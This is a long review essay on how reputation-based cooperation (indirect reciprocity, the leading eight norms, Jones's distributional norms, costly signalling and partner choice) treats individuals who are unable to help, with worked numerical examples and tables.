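Leimar and Hammerstein objected that the 1999 analysis left out obvious strategies that could invade. In their own model, individuals accumulate a score over many acts. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains that this can make it profitable for individuals to watch their own score, helping when it is poor and refusing when it is good. Someone whose score is already well above what others require gains little from helping again. This strategy is absent from a population that contains only unconditional helpers, unconditional refusers and discriminators.

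That paper avoids the problem by letting reputation depend only on the last act, so a donor has no surplus to use up. This is a fair reply for models with a constant chance of another round, but not for the stable mixture in games of fixed length. In those games, a player who helps everyone until the last round and then refuses does better than an unconditional helper, because she avoids the loss from helping one last time and nobody can punish her afterwards. The mixture is stable only because discriminators get part of this gain, and a player who counts the rounds can get all of it. A Poisson distribution of rounds has a similar weakness, since another round becomes less likely the longer the game has lasted, so a player who keeps count would eventually stop helping.

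Lotem and colleagues are nevertheless right that unconditional helping and discrimination stop being equivalent as soon as some people fail to help. It is much less certain that the resulting balance would survive if people could adopt any strategy. Leimar and Hammerstein instead let individuals take their own condition into account.

### Helping only when it is cheap

In their model an individual is in one of two states, good or poor, and only she knows which. Helping costs her c1 in the good state and a larger amount, c0, in the poor one. State-dependent reciprocity follows the standing rule when helping is cheap and never helps when it is expensive. If a share w of the population is in the good state, an individual in that state does best to follow the standing rule when

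w × r × b > c1.

The factor w appears because only people in the good state will repay her. The factor r can be read as the expected number of times she will need help before her next decision replaces her reputation. It falls below 1 when lives are short. For example, r averages 5/6 if a person has five turns as donor and five as recipient in random order. The condition has the same form as the one for strong individuals, (u/d) × w × b > c, with r in place of u/d.

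Leimar and Hammerstein used r = 0.833 and b = 1. If c1 is 0.25, the able will keep cooperating only if w exceeds 0.30, so they can do so even when nearly 70% of the population is in the poor state. By the same reasoning, someone in the poor state does best to refuse if c0 is greater than w × r × b. With half the population in each state, that product is about 0.42, so a person who can help at a cost of 0.25 does best to help, while a person whose cost is 0.60 does best to refuse and accept the damage to her reputation.

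Observers cannot see that someone is unable to help, so they judge her refusal like anyone else's. If she refuses a recipient in good standing, she loses her own good standing. She can regain it by helping somebody, but only once she is able to help again. Good standing therefore comes to reflect mostly whether a person is able to help. Leimar and Hammerstein concluded that people who can help come to form a group that mainly helps its own members.

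Someone who has just become poor still belongs to this group for a while. She keeps the reputation she earned earlier until she refuses a request for help from a person in good standing. The longer she stays poor, the less this protects her. Suppose that while poor she needs help k times and receives k requests from people in good standing, all in random order. On average, a share of 1/(k + 1) of her needs arises before the first request, while she still has her old reputation. That share is half if k is 1, 17% if k is 5, and 5% if k is 20.

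So a good reputation protects her through a short spell of poverty but not a long one. On average it covers less than one occasion of need, however long the poverty lasts. Some of this protection is also offset later. If she has refused somebody while poor, she is still in bad standing when she recovers, and on average she will need help once more before anyone asks her for help and she can redeem herself. Reputation gave more protection in the vampire-bat model of Whitlock and colleagues, because a bat with nothing to give kept its good reputation for as long as it went hungry.

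### A minority who can never help

In a simple case, the leading eight rules determine exactly what happens to people who never recover. Suppose that a share p of the population can never help, that everyone else always carries out what they intend, and that reputations are public. Suppose also that the able follow one of the leading eight rules and that helping is worthwhile for them. The calculation below is not in the published papers. It applies the table of rules from *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023). That paper's own model makes help fail more often in one group than in another.

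The able help recipients in good repute and refuse the rest, so they keep their good reputations permanently.

Someone who is unable to help refuses every recipient. If the recipient has a good reputation, all eight rules give the person who refused a bad one. If both have bad reputations, she gains a good one under L3, L4, L5 and L6 but keeps her bad one under L1, L2, L7 and L8.

Take L3 to L6, and let f be the fraction of the time that an unable person is in good repute. After each request she is good if the recipient was bad, and bad if the recipient was good. The only people in bad repute are other unable people, who make up a share p of the population and are bad for a fraction 1 − f of the time. The chance that a request comes from such a person is therefore p(1 − f), which gives

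f = p(1 − f), and so f = p/(1 + p).

If 30% of the population can never help, f is 0.3/1.3, or 23%, so an able donor who meets an unable person helps her 23% of the time. But only 70% of the donors she meets are able, so she receives help 16% of the time when she needs it, compared with 70% for an able person.

| Share of the population unable to help | Chance that an able donor helps an unable person | Needs met, unable person | Needs met, able person |
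|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 23% | 16% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 70% | 41% | 12% | 30% |

As more people become unable to help, each of them has a good reputation for more of the time but meets fewer people who could help her. Whatever the value of p, others meet at most about 17% of her needs, and they reach this maximum when 41% of people are unable to help.

These four rules let a permanently unable person regain a good reputation only when the last person who asked her for help was also unable and had a bad reputation. Her recovery doesn't depend on compassion or on anything she has done well. Sigmund, who discusses two of the rules, L3 and L6, remarks that they "rather oddly" reward a bad person for refusing another bad person.

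Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, someone who is unable to help may start with a good reputation, but she loses it the first time a person with a good reputation asks her for help. With p = 0.3, at least 70% of requests come from such people, so this takes fewer than two requests on average. Only helping could restore her reputation, so she never regains it and f is zero in the long run.

Under L1 and L2, the unable get a little help because the able sometimes make mistakes. These two rules tell a donor in bad repute to help anyone who asks, including recipients in bad repute, because doing so restores her own good reputation. If a tenth of the help intended by the able fails and p = 0.3, an able person is in bad repute about 7% of the time. During that time she helps the unable too, which meets about 4% of an unable person's needs. Under L7 and L8, a donor in bad repute refuses recipients in bad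 repute, so the unable still get no help.

People who are unable to help may also look better when opinions are private. Sigmund gives an approximation for populations in which each observer sees only a few encounters and judges them privately. Under L3, a fraction 1/(1 + √e) of observers then think well of the average person. With one failure in ten (e = 0.1), that is 76%, compared with 91% when reputations are public. If one person in such a population can never help, 24% of observers think well of her, compared with 9% when reputations are public, because an observer approves of her refusal whenever he thinks badly of the recipient. Under stern judging (L6), she is no longer at a disadvantage, but only because private opinions are effectively random and reputations carry no information.

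### What an excuse would have to record

If observers knew which donors were unable to help, they could treat them better. Each of the leading eight rules assigns a verdict to each of eight situations. Recording whether the donor had the means to help adds four more situations, because a donor without means can only refuse, but the donor and recipient may each have either reputation. With two possible verdicts in each of the twelve situations, there are 4,096 possible assessment rules instead of 256. An excusing rule keeps the original eight verdicts for donors who had the means and sets the other four so that inability does not damage a donor's reputation.

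The obvious choice is an excusing rule, which would leave a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the donor had nothing to give. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed L7, the Staying norm, which leaves the donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad reputation.

If observers always recognise inability and everyone starts with a good reputation, unable people keep their good reputation for life. An able donor would lose hers if she refused to help an unable person, so she helps. The next table compares the results when 30% of people are unable, b is 4 and c is 1. The gains are averages for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

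| Assessment rule | Needs met, unable person | Gain, unable person | Gain, able person |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L7, L8 | 0% | 0 | 2.10 |
| L3, L4, L5, L6 | 16% | 0.65 | 2.03 |
| Any of the eight, with inability excused | 70% | 2.80 | 1.80 |

Compared with the harshest rules, excusing those who are unable to help lowers each able person's payoff by 0.30 and raises each unable person's by 2.80. Helping remains worthwhile for the able as long as (1 − p)b is greater than c, the same condition as before. If b is four times c, the excuse could work as long as fewer than three quarters of the population were unable. The unable are better off than the able because they receive as much help and never give any, so the able have a reason to pretend to be weak.

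However, leaving the reputation unchanged has a serious defect. Suppose that at each request, observers fail with a small probability m to recognise that someone is unable to help. The first time this happens when the recipient has a good reputation, the person who could not help gets a bad one. If observers recognise her inability at the next request, they leave her reputation unchanged, so it stays bad. Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, she keeps her bad reputation for life.

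Under L3 to L6 she can recover, but only if observers again overlook her inability, this time when the recipient is in bad repute. The mistakes that ruin her reputation and those that restore it are both proportional to m, so m cancels out and the long-run balance is again f = p/(1 + p), as if there were no excuse. A smaller m only delays the decline. If observers overlook her inability once in a hundred requests, the excuse may protect her for most of her life, but if they overlook it once in five, she will soon be no better off than without it.

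The remedy is for observers to treat someone they recognise as unable to help as if she had helped, giving her a good reputation even if she had a bad one before. An oversight then hurts her only until the next request at which observers notice her inability. If they miss it one time in ten, she has a good reputation about 90% of the time.

To apply such a rule, observers need to know the donor's means at the moment of the request, which the act doesn't reveal. A neighbour may know that the passer-by has no car, but a stranger who hears only that he walked on does not. Observers also have to compare the donor's means with the size of the request, since somebody who could spare a meal may be unable to spare a month's rent. And when they pass on the donor's reputation, they have to pass on this information too. If one observer knows about the missing car and another doesn't, they will disagree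 about the passer-by, and later about whether other people were right to refuse him.

Observers could avoid these demands by forgiving occasional refusals without asking about the cause. Sigmund describes a tolerant form of scoring, studied by Berger, in which observers consider two of the recipient's past acts and don't hold a single refusal against him. It can keep cooperation stable even though observers know nothing about anyone's circumstances. Both acts will be involuntary refusals only about once in a hundred times for people who fail by chance one time in ten, but every time for someone who can never help.

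## Norms that reward the strong for helping the weak

The leading eight rules sort people into good and bad, and someone with nothing to give usually ends up among the bad. In *Socially Enforced Nepotism*, Jones instead defines reputation as a numerical estimate of how much a person can give. A low estimate affects how much others owe a player without marking her as bad, and under some norms they owe a good deal even to a player who can give nothing. The strong players who help her receive help from other strong players in return.

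### What help costs the strong

Players in the model repeatedly help randomly chosen members of their group. If a player with capacity α bears a cost c, the recipient gets a benefit

b = α^(1−τ) × c^τ,

where τ lies between 0 and 1 and makes each further unit of cost produce less benefit than the last. The arithmetic is easiest with τ = 1/2. The cost of giving b is then b²/α, so doubling the benefit quadruples the cost, while doubling the donor's capacity halves it.

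| Donor's capacity | Cost of giving 0.05 | Cost of giving 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 0.00013 | 0.013 |

Other values of τ change how quickly the cost falls. Doubling a donor's capacity cuts the cost of a fixed benefit to an eighth when τ = 1/4, but only to about four fifths when τ = 3/4. In every case the cost approaches zero as capacity grows but never reaches it. A very strong donor therefore needs only a small reward for giving a fixed amount of help, but she still needs one.

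### How a norm assigns reputations

A distributional norm is a shared rule for how much a donor owes a recipient, given the capacity of each. Jones writes it as a function b[x, y], the benefit that a recipient of capacity x should get from a donor of capacity y. Players cannot see one another's capacity, so a donor uses the recipient's reputation in place of x.

Observers use the same function in reverse to work out the donor's reputation. Suppose the norm is to give a fifth of one's capacity to anyone with a reputation of 0.1. A player who gives such a person 0.38 then earns a reputation of 1.9, and a player who gives 0.1 earns a reputation of 0.5. Each player's reputation depends on the reputations of the people they helped, which depend in turn on whom those people have helped. Jones compares the calculation to the way search engines rank a web page by the ranks of the pages that link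 to it.

This circular calculation can converge on the players' true capacities, as it does in one simulation of 40 players who start with random private opinions of one another. In each round, every player helps five others. Each observer sees three of those five gifts, makes a new estimate of the donor's capacity and averages it with the old one. Most of the leading eight norms do badly when opinions are private, but their observers can only judge a player good or bad, whereas the observers in this simulation learn the exact size of each gift they see.

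### When a norm is stable

A norm is stable if each self-interested player does best by following it when everyone else does. Jones sets three conditions for stability. The first two compare B(y) with C(y, α). B(y) is the total help that someone with reputation y receives under the norm. C(y, α) is the total cost to a player of capacity α of giving the help required of someone with capacity y.

First, every player who takes part must come out ahead:

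B(α) − C(α, α) > 0.

Second, nobody may gain by posing as weaker or stronger than she is:

B(α) − C(α, α) > B(y) − C(y, α) for every y other than α.

If net benefits rise too slowly with capacity, the strong will pretend to be weak to avoid the burden of helping, but if those benefits rise too fast, the weak will work hard to look strong.

The third condition penalises inconsistent treatment, such as being generous to some recipients and stingy to others. When no single capacity fits all of a player's gifts, observers assign an intermediate reputation, counting shortfalls more heavily than excesses. Suppose τ = 1/2 and the norm tells a donor to give each of two recipients half her capacity, but she gives them 0.6 and 0.2. If observers give excesses half the weight of shortfalls, her reputation is 0.77. Giving 0.45 to both would have cost her the same and earned a reputation of 0.89. A strong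 player therefore can't lower her costs by neglecting the weak and giving lavishly to the strong.

Pure altruism fails the second condition. In its simplest form, each player gives every recipient the amount that maximises the recipient's benefit minus her own cost. With τ = 1/2, this amount is half the donor's capacity, whoever the recipient is. Suppose half the players have a capacity of 1.9 and half a capacity of 0.1. The strong give 0.95 at a cost of 0.475, and the weak give 0.05 at a cost of 0.025. Everyone receives 0.5 on average, so a strong player's net gain per turn is 0.025. If she gives only 0.05, others take her for a weak player, she still receives 0.5, and her net gain rises to 0.475. Once every strong player does this, nobody receives more than 0.05.

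The second condition also means that observers don't need to check whether a person who gives nothing is really helpless, as they would under a rule that excused the helpless. It is enough that the norm makes that position unattractive to anyone who could do better. The norm must therefore always treat the helpless worse than the strong.

### Balanced exchange

The least generous norm that Jones studies is balanced reciprocity, under which each player gives another exactly as much as she gets. The weaker of the two sets the amount, since she finds giving more expensive. With τ = 1/2, a player of capacity x does best to exchange x/2. (The general formula printed in the paper would give 2x here, which would leave her worse off than no exchange at all, and is probably a misprint.)

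When a player of capacity 1.9 meets one of capacity 0.1, each therefore gives 0.05. The weak player loses 0.025 by giving and gains 0.025 net. The strong player loses 0.0013 and gains nearly 0.049 net. Two players of capacity 1.9 would each give 0.95 and gain 0.475 net, so a weak player has little to offer a strong one. A player with no capacity gets nothing.

Under this norm, nobody gains by misrepresenting their strength. A strong player who poses as weaker reduces exchanges she would like to increase, and a weak player who poses as stronger commits herself to exchanges she cannot sustain. Yet when exchange is exactly balanced, the players never reach this state unless they begin in it. In simulations, their estimates of one another fail to converge, and many become wildly exaggerated. Jones compares the problem to two players of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last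 move. If one of them starts by refusing to cooperate, they never reach steady cooperation.

Another possible reason is that observers learn almost nothing about a donor's strength from a gift of 0.05 to a player of capacity 0.1. Under the formula, that amount is correct for every donor whose capacity is at least 0.1, and a slightly larger gift is not correct for any donor.

Jones's remedy is for the stronger player to give slightly more than she gets, much as a forgiving version of tit-for-tat overlooks an occasional refusal. If the surplus grows with the donor's capacity, gifts to weak players also become informative again. He calls the resulting norm "almost balanced reciprocity". The weak are only slightly better off under it, but it shows that reputations based on past giving need at least a little generosity from the strong to stabilize.

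### Generalized reciprocity

The strong player in the example could easily give more. If she gives the weak player 0.5, ten times as much, her cost rises from 0.0013 to 0.13. The weak player gains an extra 0.45, and the pair's combined net gain rises from 0.07 to 0.39. But the strong player still gets only 0.05 in return, so she loses 0.08 on the relationship. She will accept this loss only if it helps her keep something more valuable, such as the 0.475 she gains from each exchange with an equal.

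Under generalized reciprocity, strong players give substantial help to weak ones, including those with a capacity of zero, because other strong players reward them for it. Money cannot easily support this kind of help because, as Jones points out, it turns indirect reciprocity into a series of two-person trades. A community that tracks reputations can choose to give credit for help that nobody paid for.

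How generous can such a norm be before the strong start to feign weakness? A case with only two kinds of players, simpler than those in the paper, gives an exact answer. Suppose a share w of the group has capacity S and the rest are completely helpless. With τ = 1/2, the strong do best to give one another S/2 at a cost of S/4. Each also gives h to any helpless player she is asked to help, at a cost of h²/S. A strong player who poses as helpless pays nothing and receives h whenever her donor is strong. Honesty pays if

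w × S/4 > w × h + (1 − w) × h²/S,

and solving this for h gives

h < (S/2) × √w / (1 + √w).

The next table shows the limit for S = 1.9. The last column takes into account that only strong donors have anything to give.

| Share of the group that is strong | Most a strong donor can give a helpless player | As a share of what the strong give one another | Average received by a helpless player per turn |
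|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.46 | 49% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 41% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 24% | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.0009 |

The helpless would get nothing from balanced exchange, so reputation can do a great deal for them without altruism or kinship. But the strong can never give the helpless as much as half of what they give one another. The gift of 0.5 in the earlier example is just over the limit, even if almost everybody is strong. When the helpless greatly outnumber the strong, the norm can stay stable only if each gift is smaller, and donors are also harder to find.

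The limit rises in proportion to S, so strong players who became ten times as capable could give ten times as much. This assumes that they also value one another's help ten times as much, which is true in the model because the amount of help a player wants has no upper limit and doesn't depend on her strength.

Real strong individuals may need much less. Let g be the net gain that a strong player gets from an exchange with another strong player, in place of S/4. The condition becomes

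w × g > w × h + (1 − w) × h²/S.

As S grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves the condition g > h. Greater capacity removes the burden of helping but not the temptation to pose as helpless, which depends on how much the helpless receive. If the strong gain 0.1 from one another while the helpless receive 0.39, the strong do better by feigning weakness, however small the burden of helping becomes. If everyone can see who is strong, nobody can feign weakness and the term w × h drops out. Any positive g is then enough once S is large, as long as the strong withhold their help from those who refuse the weak.

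### When observers know what a gift cost

Observers can use a more generous norm if they know something about the cost of a gift as well as its size. Jones cites the passage in Mark's Gospel about the poor widow whose two small coins count for more than the large gifts of the rich. Similarly, observers can give a weak player more credit than a strong one for providing the same benefit at greater cost.

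This helps because a strong player who poses as weak gives what a weak player would give but finds it much easier. With τ = 1/2, capacity is b²/c. A donor who gives up 0.025 to provide a benefit of 0.05 has a capacity of 0.1, while one who gives up only 0.0013 to provide the same benefit has a capacity of 1.9. An observer who knows both b and c detects the pretence at once, and even partial knowledge makes it less rewarding. The group can then treat weak players better without tempting strong ones to pose as weak.

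Knowing the cost of help is less useful for recognising players who can give nothing, because a helpless player and a strong player who chooses not to help both give zero at zero cost. A player who is almost helpless can still show good faith with a gift that is small but costly for them.

In his simulations, Jones uses a version of this more generous norm that he calls generalized reciprocity. The observers therefore already know more than the size of each gift.

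### Why permanent strength need not end the sharing

The strong players in this model never expect to become weak. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) reaches a much less hopeful result for people who are sure to stay rich. In the paper's game, members of a group put part of their income into a pool, and everyone gets an equal share of it. If anyone contributes less than the norm requires, sharing stops for good. Extra income is worth less to a person the more she has, so pooling raises the group's total welfare.

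The richest member has the strongest reason to break the norm. Suppose one of two people earns 80% of their joint income and the norm tells both to pool everything. She ends up with 50% in every period, and if the other person punished her by ending the sharing, she would get the other 30% back. As in the model of Whitlock and colleagues, sharing fails if fortunes never reverse and becomes easier the more often they do. However small the chance of a reversal, people who are patient enough can sustain the norm.

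The effect of inequality depends on how steeply contributions rise with income. If the share of income that people owe rises no faster than income itself, greater future inequality never makes the norm harder to sustain. If the share rises faster, more inequality at first makes cooperation harder, because it increases the burden on the rich. At higher levels, more inequality can make cooperation easier, because the rich would then lose more if their incomes fell. The easiest norm to sustain therefore requires relatively more from the rich as inequality begins to grow, and relatively less once inequality is severe.

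The two models differ in what the rich can get from the group. In the pooling game, a rich member gets the same share as everyone else, and always less than she put in, so she has a reason to contribute only if she might become poor. In Jones's model, the recipient can gain much more from help than the donor loses by giving it, and a strong player receives more help than a weak one does. Even a player who will always be strong has a reason to help the weak, as long as other strong players have something she wants and make it depend on how she treats the weak.

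### How groups choose between norms

Both almost balanced and generalized reciprocity are stable once everyone in a group follows them, and so are many norms in between. A group therefore may not adopt a generous norm even if it is stable. Jones studies this choice with groups of 40 in which some players follow almost balanced reciprocity and others generalized reciprocity.

In a group split evenly between generalized and balanced reciprocity, every player has two reputations, one under each norm, and players misjudge those who follow the other norm. Followers of generalized reciprocity rate a player who follows balanced reciprocity and has a capacity of 1.925 at only 1.156, because she gives little to the weak. Followers of balanced reciprocity rate a player who follows generalized reciprocity and has a capacity of 1.725 at 1.958, slightly above her capacity.

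If players stick to their norms, those who follow the more common one usually do better. Both kinds do better in groups with more generous players, but not by enough to make up for being in the minority. Whichever norm starts out common in the whole population eventually takes over. The balanced norm can therefore persist even though it leaves the average player worse off.

The result changes when groups compromise. In one version, every group settles on an intermediate norm that comes as close as possible to what its members already give, and both kinds of players gain. Strong players influence this norm more than weak ones do. Strong followers of balanced reciprocity pull it towards larger net benefits for the strongest, including themselves, while strong followers of generalized reciprocity pull it towards larger net benefits for the average member. In groups of the same composition, the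 balanced players usually do slightly better.

Generalized reciprocity still spreads because group members are related, so generous players tend to be in groups together. Jones sets the average relatedness at 0.06, about half that of first cousins. Even when generous players are very rare in the population, each can expect about 2.3 of the 39 others in her group to share her norm. Together these players, especially the strong ones, move the group's compromise towards generosity. Groups with more generous norms have more offspring on average, so generous players become more common.

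In another version, the two original types refuse to compromise and a third type adopts whatever intermediate norm best fits its group. This flexible type usually does better than both others and becomes common. A rare generous player then faces few committed opponents, and a handful of generous relatives can sway the flexible majority. In the simulations, generous players can eventually invade a population that begins as a mixture of balanced and flexible players. The population then becomes a mixture of generous and flexible players and never goes back.

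### What reputation can do without kinship

The three stability conditions don't depend on relatedness, so once generalized reciprocity is established, self-interested strangers have reason to help the helpless, provided that observers have the necessary information and the strong still want one another's help. But the argument that the norm can spread when it is rare does depend on kinship. If members of a group are no more closely related than strangers, a rare generous player has no generous relatives around her. The slight advantage that balanced players have within compromising groups would then probably prevail, and compromise would make sharing less generous.

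Kinship matters because help for a relative is a public good among everyone related to her. Jones (2025), in *Extraordinary siblings*, illustrates this with three brothers, one of whom needs help and can never repay it. A brother acting alone should help if the cost to him is less than half the benefit, because each of his genes has an even chance of being shared with the brother in need. But his help also promotes the genes of the other potential helper, at no cost to that brother. If the two agree to help together, with capacities α₁ and α₂ and α₁ the larger, each should help up to a cost-benefit ratio of

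½(α₁ + α₂) / (α₁ + ½α₂).

This effective relatedness is 0.67 if the brothers are equally able and 0.5 if one of them can give nothing. With capacities of 1.9 and 0.1 it is only 0.51, so a strong brother has little to gain from an agreement with a weak one. The stronger brother could also cheat by letting the weaker one contribute and then breaking his promise, so in a single round the threshold falls back to 0.5. It comes close to the values above only if the brothers can expect many more rounds.

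More helpers can raise the threshold further. Jones (2017), in *Kin selection and ethnic group selection*, gives a formula for groups that act together. If a group of n people helps another group of the same size, and everyone is related to everyone else by r, the effective relatedness is

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With n = 40 and r = 0.06, this is 0.72. An individual acting alone would need a benefit almost 17 times the cost, but the group acting together would need only 1.4 times. If r is zero, the formula gives zero for a group of any size, so social enforcement can strengthen the effect of kinship but cannot replace it.

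A relatedness of 0.06 is reasonable for small societies. Jones reports a median of 0.058 within subdivisions of ten tribal populations, with a range of 0.006 to 0.119, and a median of 0.141 for 13 populations of foragers. As a rule of thumb, individuals do best to favour the norm that is best for the average member only if relatedness is well above 1/n, which is 0.025 in a group of 40. The least related of the tribal populations are far below this threshold.

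Anthropologists have long observed the kind of generosity the model is meant to explain. Jones quotes Meyer Fortes on people who seek out remote members of their clan and immediately receive hospitality. Such reports fit the model, but they don't show that concern for reputation among the strong drives the hospitality, or that the norm spread in the way the simulations suggest.

In Siegel's account of the research, written for the University of Utah, Jones says the theory "doesn't work with just a random group of individuals". He adds that the mathematics fails for groups as large as nations, though feelings that evolved in small societies might still affect how people treat those they think of as distant kin. If the strong and the weak share no ancestors, as with AI systems and humans, a generous norm would have to become common in some other way before reputation could keep it stable.

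## Helping the weak as a display of ability, and the choice of partners

Someone who rarely needs help may still want a mate, an ally or a business partner, and capable people are more attractive in all three roles. If only capable people can spare the resources to help, helping is evidence of capability. A strong individual could therefore gain by helping the weak even if she never needs help herself.

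Lotem, Fishman and Stone developed this idea in 2003. In a population where some people cannot help or find it difficult, a person's record of helping reveals something about their ability as well as their strategy. Observers can use that information outside the donation game, when they decide whom to mate or work with. According to Johnstone and Bshary's summary of the result in *Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions* (2007), individuals who can help easily can benefit from helping recipients who cannot reciprocate, because doing so advertises their condition to potential partners who can.

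Let v be the value of one act of help as a display, on top of anything it earns through indirect reciprocity. The display separates the two types if

c_H < v < c_L,

where c_H is the cost of helping for a high-quality individual and c_L the cost for a low-quality one. "Quality" in this literature means any hidden trait, such as health or skill, that makes someone a better partner.

Suppose v is 0.5. A skilled mechanic whose cost is 0.1 gains 0.4 by repairing a notorious miser's car, even though the repair does not improve her reputation under simple standing. A mechanic whose cost is 1 would lose 0.5 on the same repair. She does better to help only people in good standing, because only that help also brings her a return from third parties. In the stable outcome, high-quality individuals help everyone, while the others help only people in good standing or refuse to help at all.

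Low-capacity recipients lacked unconditional help under the leading eight rules. A donor who wants to display her strength helps them despite their bad reputations, even at u = 0, as long as v exceeds her cost.

### What keeps the display honest

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, model a group of n people who are each either strong or weak. Anyone can provide a benefit to every other member, at a cost of c_H for a strong person and c_L for a weak one. Members know their own strength but nobody else's. Everyone then picks an ally, and each person who picks you brings you a payoff of A. If only the strong provide the benefit, people choose their allies at random from among those who did. With a share w of the group strong, n people choose among wn helpers, so each helper attracts 1/w allies on average and earns A/w. The display is honest when

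c_L > A/w > c_H.

Suppose an ally is worth 1, and a strong person loses 2 by helping while a weak person loses 8. If a quarter of the group is strong, each helper receives 4 from allies, so a strong person gains 2 overall and a weak person who copied her would lose 4 overall. If 60% are strong, each helper receives only 1.7, and the strong do better to stop helping. If 10% are strong, each helper receives 10, and the weak have a reason to copy them. Helping is an honest signal of strength only when the strong make up between an eighth and a half of the group.

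Greater inequality widens this range. If weak people cannot help at all, the lower limit disappears. If the strong lose almost nothing by helping, the upper limit disappears too. Gintis and colleagues point out that the strong may lose nothing by helping, or even gain from the act itself. The display is reliable because the weak can't help without losing too much, so the strong do not have to suffer.

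Observers must also gain enough from watching to justify the effort. If a quarter of the population is strong, an observer in a group of 20 can raise her chance of finding a strong ally from 25% to nearly 100% by watching. If 90% are strong, she would probably find one without watching. If only 1% are strong, watching raises her chance from 1% to 17%, because most groups of 20 contain no strong member.

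Once an audience is convinced of a helper's quality, it learns nothing from further help. Gintis and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each period as a separate game, as if nobody could infer a person's quality from earlier periods. That is reasonable for health or current wealth, but less so for permanent strength. If the strong stay strong and people remember it, one demonstration is enough for each new audience, but someone who is weak for life needs help repeatedly.

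The weak gain from the displays while they last. The benefit goes to every member, whatever they have given, so in a group of 40 with ten strong members, a person with nothing to give receives ten gifts in each period.

But the condition for honesty doesn't include the size of the benefit. Gintis and colleagues calculate that a display can harm other members and still leave the group better off on average, if it leads to enough alliances with strong partners. Their model also covers people who display their strength by punishing members who fail to contribute, some of whom may have had nothing to contribute.

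### Does help flow down the ranks?

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued early on that generosity is a display. His handicap principle holds that animals advertise their quality by taking on burdens that inferior rivals cannot bear. In his account of altruism, helpers gain prestige, and higher-ranking animals help lower-ranking ones.

In Zahavi's account, helpers give to show onlookers that they have enough to spare. A gift to someone who cannot return it shows this especially clearly, because nobody can mistake it for a trade. Leimar and Hammerstein's state-dependent reciprocity instead predicts that able individuals mainly help one another.

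Zahavi drew much of his evidence from Arabian babblers, small birds that live in groups and post sentinels. *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler (Turdoides squamiceps), a cooperative breeder* describes 12 groups, each with two adult males and one adult female. The dominant male stood guard more than any other bird. He often replaced the second-ranking male at the post, and often fed him as he did, whereas subordinates hardly ever replaced a dominant bird directly. About a third of all replacements came less than a minute after the sentinel took over. Both replacements and feeding increased during courtship, when competition over breeding was greatest, and fell again when incubation began.

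The birds seem to compete to guard, because they interrupt others that have just started, and they would have no reason to do so if guarding were only a burden. Having more offspring to protect might explain why a dominant male guards more, but not why he feeds his rival. The observations are much weaker evidence that display benefits the helpless. The male he fed was a healthy adult and his closest competitor, and the dominant male interfered less when yearlings guarded. Help in these groups went to lower-ranking birds, but perhaps only to those one rank below the helper.

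Smith and Bliege Bird (2000) provide a closer, human case by applying the theory to turtle hunting and public feasting among the Meriam of Torres Strait, Australia. Hunting turtles is costly and reveals strength, skill, leadership and willingness to take risks. The hunters provide the meat unconditionally, so people who could never repay them can still eat it.

### Rewards that cost the observer nothing

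Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, complain that researchers often use "indirect reciprocity" for any benefit that comes through third parties. They distinguish indirect reciprocity from reputation-based partner choice, in which people first build reputations by helping and then choose one another for relationships that benefit both sides. The table draws on their comparison.

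| | Indirect reciprocity | Reputation-based partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer does | Pays a cost to help the helper | Picks the helper for a profitable relationship |
| What the observer goes by | The helper's past acts | The helper's likely future value |
| Must the original help benefit anyone? | Yes | No |
| Does competition increase the amount of help? | No | Yes |

Partner choice has two advantages for the weak. Observers reward a helper by choosing them as a partner, which is in the observers' own interest, so the group needs no norm to make them do it. The reward also doesn't depend on the recipient's record. Roberts and colleagues argue that indirect reciprocity cannot explain gifts to charity, because donors can't make such gifts depend on whether the recipients have helped anyone. That claim is too strong if observers excuse people who are unable to help, but it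 is a fair criticism of rules based only on what the recipient did.

Experiments support the basic mechanism. In the usual design, people contribute to a common good and then play a second game with partners they can choose. Roberts and colleagues report that people contribute more when others can see it, and more still when they know that partner choice will follow. The larger contributors also get more profitable partnerships. An analysis of online fundraising, where the people the charity serves could not repay the donors, found that when men made large donations to attractive female fundraisers, other men responded with large donations of their own.

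Generosity with an obvious motive can backfire. Roberts and colleagues note that onlookers may see it as strategic, and that some people hide their good deeds or avoid helping in public.

A donor who is competing for partners also need not care whether her help does any good. In one model of courtship, suitors can do best by offering gifts that are expensive but worthless. In some experiments, people contribute to a public good even when their contribution cannot affect the outcome, apparently to be seen contributing. Roberts and colleagues concede that the theory does not predict whether people will compete through helpful acts or wasteful ones. They suggest that helpful acts may have had an initial advantage because observers already used them to judge how a partner would behave.

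The weak also gain, if at all, only from the first stage, when people compete for partners by helping. The theory predicts that the most helpful people will choose one another, so lasting relationships form among the able and exclude people with nothing to give.

### Choosing whom to help

People can also use reputations to choose whom they help, instead of being matched with recipients at random. The return for helping still comes through indirect reciprocity.

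*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* tests this in simulations of 10,000 individuals on 100 islands over 10,000 generations, with b only twice c. Everyone started with a score of zero, which changed to +1 when they helped and −1 when they refused. When donors and recipients were paired at random, donors helped in 52% of encounters. In another version, a donor could reject candidates from her group of 100 until she found one with a positive score or had sampled about 100 candidates. Cooperation rose to 96%.

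Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a refuser lowers her own score. If she can choose her partner, she can help somebody else instead and keep her good score. With random pairing, the people who received help had an average score of −0.13, so donors hardly discriminated. With choice, the average was 0.92. Choice also removed the advantage of standing over image scoring. Standing produced 85% cooperation with random pairing, against 52% for image scoring, but both reached 96% with choice.

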